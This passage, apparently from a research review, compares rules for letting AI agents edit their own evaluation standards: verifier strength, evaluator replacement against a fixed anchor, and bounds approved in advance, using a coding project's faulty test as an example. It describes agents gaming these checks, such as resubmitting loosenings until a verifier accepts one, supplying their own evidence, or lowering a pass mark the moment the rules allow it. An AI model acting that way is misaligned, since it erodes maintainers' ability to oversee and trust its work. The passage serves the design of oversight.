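Legitimate changes went through about as often with the check as without it. The main drawback is that the owner has to edit the file by hand to change a protected setting. The tool blocks the change even when the owner asks for it in conversation, because it can't distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's.

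### Deciding by recoverability and verifier strength

Wang and Qi's rule, mentioned earlier, disregards the direction of a change. Stated exactly, it lets a change go live without human approval only if

> g = 0 and σ ≥ σ_min.

Here g is 0 if the system can restore the old version without a new approval, and 1 if it can't. The verifier's strength, σ, measures how well its verdicts agree with those of a trusted reference, and σ_min is the lowest strength the project accepts. If nobody has measured σ, the system holds the change for a human and records what is missing.

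Wang and Qi measure strength by the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. In one test, a reference program passed 38 of 80 recorded attempts at airline tasks and failed the other 42. A language model judging the same attempts wrongly passed four and wrongly failed eight. It therefore passed 34 attempts, 30 of them correctly, and failed 46, 38 of them correctly. Its strength was

> σ = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) ≈ 0.70.

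A verifier that passes everything has a strength of 0, but its plain accuracy can still be high. If 95% of the attempts were good, it would be 95% accurate.

Verifiers of similar strength can carry different risks. A second verifier had a strength of 0.67, but it wrongly passed 21% of failed attempts, compared with 10% for the language model. Only wrongful passes let worse changes through, so Wang and Qi suggest limiting them separately. Showing that a verifier wrongly passes no more than 5% of failures takes about 59 different failed tasks, all judged correctly. Repeating a few tasks isn't enough, since all four of the language model's wrongful passes came from one task.

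The experiments support some parts of the rule better than others, and there is good evidence that a project needs to measure its verifier. The gate meant to penalise unbalanced training data ignored the imbalance in 9 of 37 configurations. Deleting all information about imbalance from the input and checking whether the scores change would expose this. Wang and Qi remedied the problem by replacing the general instruction with a numerical limit. On matched inputs where one source supplied most of the data, the gate then gave a suitably low score in 30 of 30 runs, compared with 0 of 30 before.

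There is less evidence that weaker verifiers select worse changes. Wang and Qi randomly reversed a reference verifier's verdicts until its strength fell to about zero. The changes it then selected scored 6.7 percentage points lower, but with 20 test tasks this could easily be chance. They estimate that a clear answer would take about 220 tasks. They don't propose a general value for σ_min.

For a written standard, the decision would depend on σ. Measuring σ requires a reference independent of the standard being revised, such as a set of patches that maintainers have judged by hand. The measurement applies to only one model with one set of instructions, so if an edit changes the verifier's instructions, the project has to measure σ again before the verifier can approve anything else.

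In return, a good loosening could take effect without waiting for a human. But Wang and Qi exclude adversarial agents from their analysis, and the agent's incentive to loosen the standard is a large part of the reason to require human ratification. An agent could keep proposing loosenings until the verifier accepted one, just as it could resubmit a bad patch until it passed.

### Replacing the evaluator against fixed ground truth

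The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators automatically. Its archive holds many workspaces, each with agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge the results, and an agent that edits the workspace. Iacob and colleagues divide the search into periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces challengers to that evaluator.
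2. At the end of the epoch, the system tests the evaluator and its challengers on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For code review, the anchor consists of patches already labelled as accepted or rejected.
3. A challenger takes over only if its lower confidence bound on the anchor is higher than the current evaluator's.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents and their work, and rescores them as the search returns to them.

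The lower confidence bound favours evaluators with a long record. If an evaluator judges s anchor examples correctly and f incorrectly, its bound is a low percentile of the Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, which describes the plausible values of its true accuracy. At the 5th percentile, a challenger that gets 9 of 10 examples right has a bound of about 0.64, so it can't displace an evaluator that gets 80 of 100 right, whose bound is about 0.73.

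A replacement can still be a mistake. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the anchor. If the system's estimate for each candidate is within η of Q, then

> Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η,

so the new evaluator could be slightly worse. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy, whereas the guarantee for tightenings covers every individual output.

Erasing the old scores was important. In a control run that kept them, the ranking of agents barely changed after an evaluator was replaced. Rescoring costs money, so the opportunities to replace an evaluator become rarer as the search goes on. If the gap between opportunities doubles each time, the total rescoring is at most twice the evaluation budget.

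The best coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluation. It is unclear how much of this gain came from better evaluators. The winning agent appeared after the third of 11 replacements, and every reviewer before the final one accepted nearly all patches, good or bad, so those reviewers can't have guided the search much.

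Work on the reviewer may have indirectly helped the coder, because 83% of the accepted code changes affected code shared by the two or changed both roles. Some of the difference may also be luck, since there was only one search per method.

The final reviewer was better at telling passing patches from failing ones. On patches that it and an earlier reviewer had both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, down from 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of the passing ones, down from 89%. That may be a good tradeoff for a search that can generate more patches, but the maintainers of a software project might not want a reviewer that rejects about half of the good ones, and the ratification rule would have given them the choice.

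Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits how the evaluators can develop. They can drift if the anchor is noisy or biased, and even with a good anchor they are confined to the distinctions it already contains. If none of the anchor's patches exposes a password, an evaluator gains nothing by learning to catch patches that do.

Extra objectives can partly overcome this. In one experiment, a reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The search found a reviewer that accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and agreed with the anchor's decisions 80% of the time. But the researchers had to notice the bias and choose the objective. The agents can change their evaluators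 only because people control the anchor and the rules for replacement, so the approach depends on a fixed outside standard.

### Approving bounds in advance

A human can also approve a range of standards and let the agent move within it. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule like this for fleets of robots. Each robot has a role that determines what it may do. It can move to a more restricted role once enough other robots confirm that the move is a restriction.

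For expansions, the operator sets limits in advance on dimensions such as payload and battery use. Let c* be the baseline role set by the operator and c′ the role that the robot requests. On each dimension, the request must satisfy

> Δ(c*, c′) ≤ B,

where Δ is how far the new role exceeds the baseline and B is the limit. Many small expansions therefore can't add up to more than B. A robot also gains nothing by restricting itself first and then asking for a larger expansion, because the system always measures from the baseline.

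The operator still has to sign each expansion, but can do so in advance by issuing a token that covers expansions up to a certain total. Once the token runs out, the operator has to sign each expansion as it is requested. Some requests always go to the operator, including requests for reserved roles and moves between two roles when neither is stricter.

In simulated fleets of up to 100 robots, the protocol rejected all four kinds of attack that Qin and colleagues tried, including forged signatures and repeated small expansions. But they assumed that the operator typically replied in 85 milliseconds, so the simulation tests the signatures and the arithmetic, not whether a person can judge which expansions are safe.

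Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, apply a similar idea to AI agents that change over time. The user sets a ceiling B, which contains every effect that the agent may ever have under the grant. The agent's active authority can shrink freely, but it can expand only with suitable evidence. Whatever the agent proposes, the system keeps just the part inside the ceiling:

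> P = P_proposed ∩ B.

Only a new grant from the user can change B. Each grant lists the kinds of change to the agent or its task under which it remains valid, and any other change suspends it. For example, replacing the reviewer model could suspend a coding project's approved bounds. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how well this works, and they acknowledge that choosing the ceiling is difficult, because a high ceiling gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work.

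To apply this to an evaluation standard, the maintainers could ratify an outer standard U and let the agent adopt any S′ with A(S′) ⊆ A(U). Mathematically, this is the baseline-relative rule with a more lenient baseline. Suppose the project normally requires a reviewer score of 7 but lets the agent lower this to 6. An agent that gains from passing will probably do so as soon as it can. Requiring evidence won't prevent this if the agent can produce the evidence itself, and Zhang and Zhang say the security guarantee is then no tighter than the ceiling. The maintainers should therefore either require evidence from an independent source or approve a minimum of 6 only if they could accept it every day.

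They should also check what the standard would accept with every limit at its most lenient. A reviewer score of 6 might be acceptable for short patches, while long patches might need a 7. Separate limits on score and length would still let the agent accept long patches that score 6.

### What each rule does with a faulty test

Correcting a faulty test is an awkward case for the ratification rule, because the correction can loosen the standard in a way that everyone should want. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, while others check too little and let incomplete work pass.

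The audit suggests that AI agents can find many faulty tests, but people should still look for what the tests leave out. An automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks, and agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher made the final judgement, and this process identified 200 broken tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and "not broken" was never their most common verdict. They identified 249 broken tasks and were more likely than the agents to notice tests that checked too little.

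When a standard is frozen, such faults can look like limits on the agent's ability. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the best score on that benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit mentioned earlier found the faulty tests.

The table below compares the rules on three edits from the coding project. The agent could add a 41st test, correct the date format that test 12 expects, or adopt the rubric that gives correctness 70% of the weight and raises the pass mark to 7.5. Each cell shows whether the agent could make the edit without asking a human.

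| Rule | Add a test | Correct test 12 | Reweight the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratification of loosenings | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen standard | No | No | No |
| Refusal of all self-edits | No | No | No |
| Recoverability and verifier strength | If a strong enough verifier approves | If a strong enough verifier approves | If a strong enough verifier approves |
| Replacement against ground truth | If the anchor score improves | If the anchor score improves | If the anchor score improves |
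| Bounds approved in advance | Yes | If the bounds already allow it | If the bounds already allow it |

The rules that might let the agent correct test 12 on its own all depend on something that people got right beforehand. A verifier needs reliable reference judgements. Replacement against ground truth works if the anchor contains correctly labelled patches with dates, but if test 12 supplied the labels, the system would favour evaluators that repeat the test's mistake. Bounds help only if they allow the correction, and maintainers who had foreseen this fault would have fixed the test. They could set a more general bound that lets the agent drop any two tests, but it might drop the one that catches exposed passwords.

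The reweighted rubric also shows a drawback of flexible bounds. It admits three pairs of ratings that the original standard rejected. Suppose the maintainers had approved an outer standard with equal weights and a minimum of 6. Everything that passes the new rubric would also pass that outer standard, so the agent could adopt the rubric without asking them. But the outer standard accepts 45 of the 121 possible pairs, compared with 28 for the original, so the maintainers would have to be comfortable with 17 new pairs to allow the three they might want. Under the protocol for robot fleets, a mixed change like this would probably go to the operator anyway.

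For test 12, the ratification rule seems a reasonable compromise. The agent can find the fault and write the correction, and the maintainer only has to approve it. Under a freeze, the agent could report the fault, but someone else would have to correct the test. Even if 12 of the project's 40 tests (30%) needed correcting, reviewing the corrections at $50 each would cost $600.

While it waits, the agent could add a test that requires the correct date format. Because this tightens the standard, it can take effect immediately. No patch that handles dates could then pass, because the two tests would contradict each other, but the project would at least stop accepting wrong dates. That makes sense if wrong dates corrupt users' data, but less sense if the project urgently needs a patch that handles dates.

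A request to correct test 12 should quote the written requirement for dates and include a patch that meets the requirement but fails the test. As with other requests, the maintainer shouldn't rely on the agent's label or approve several corrections as a batch.
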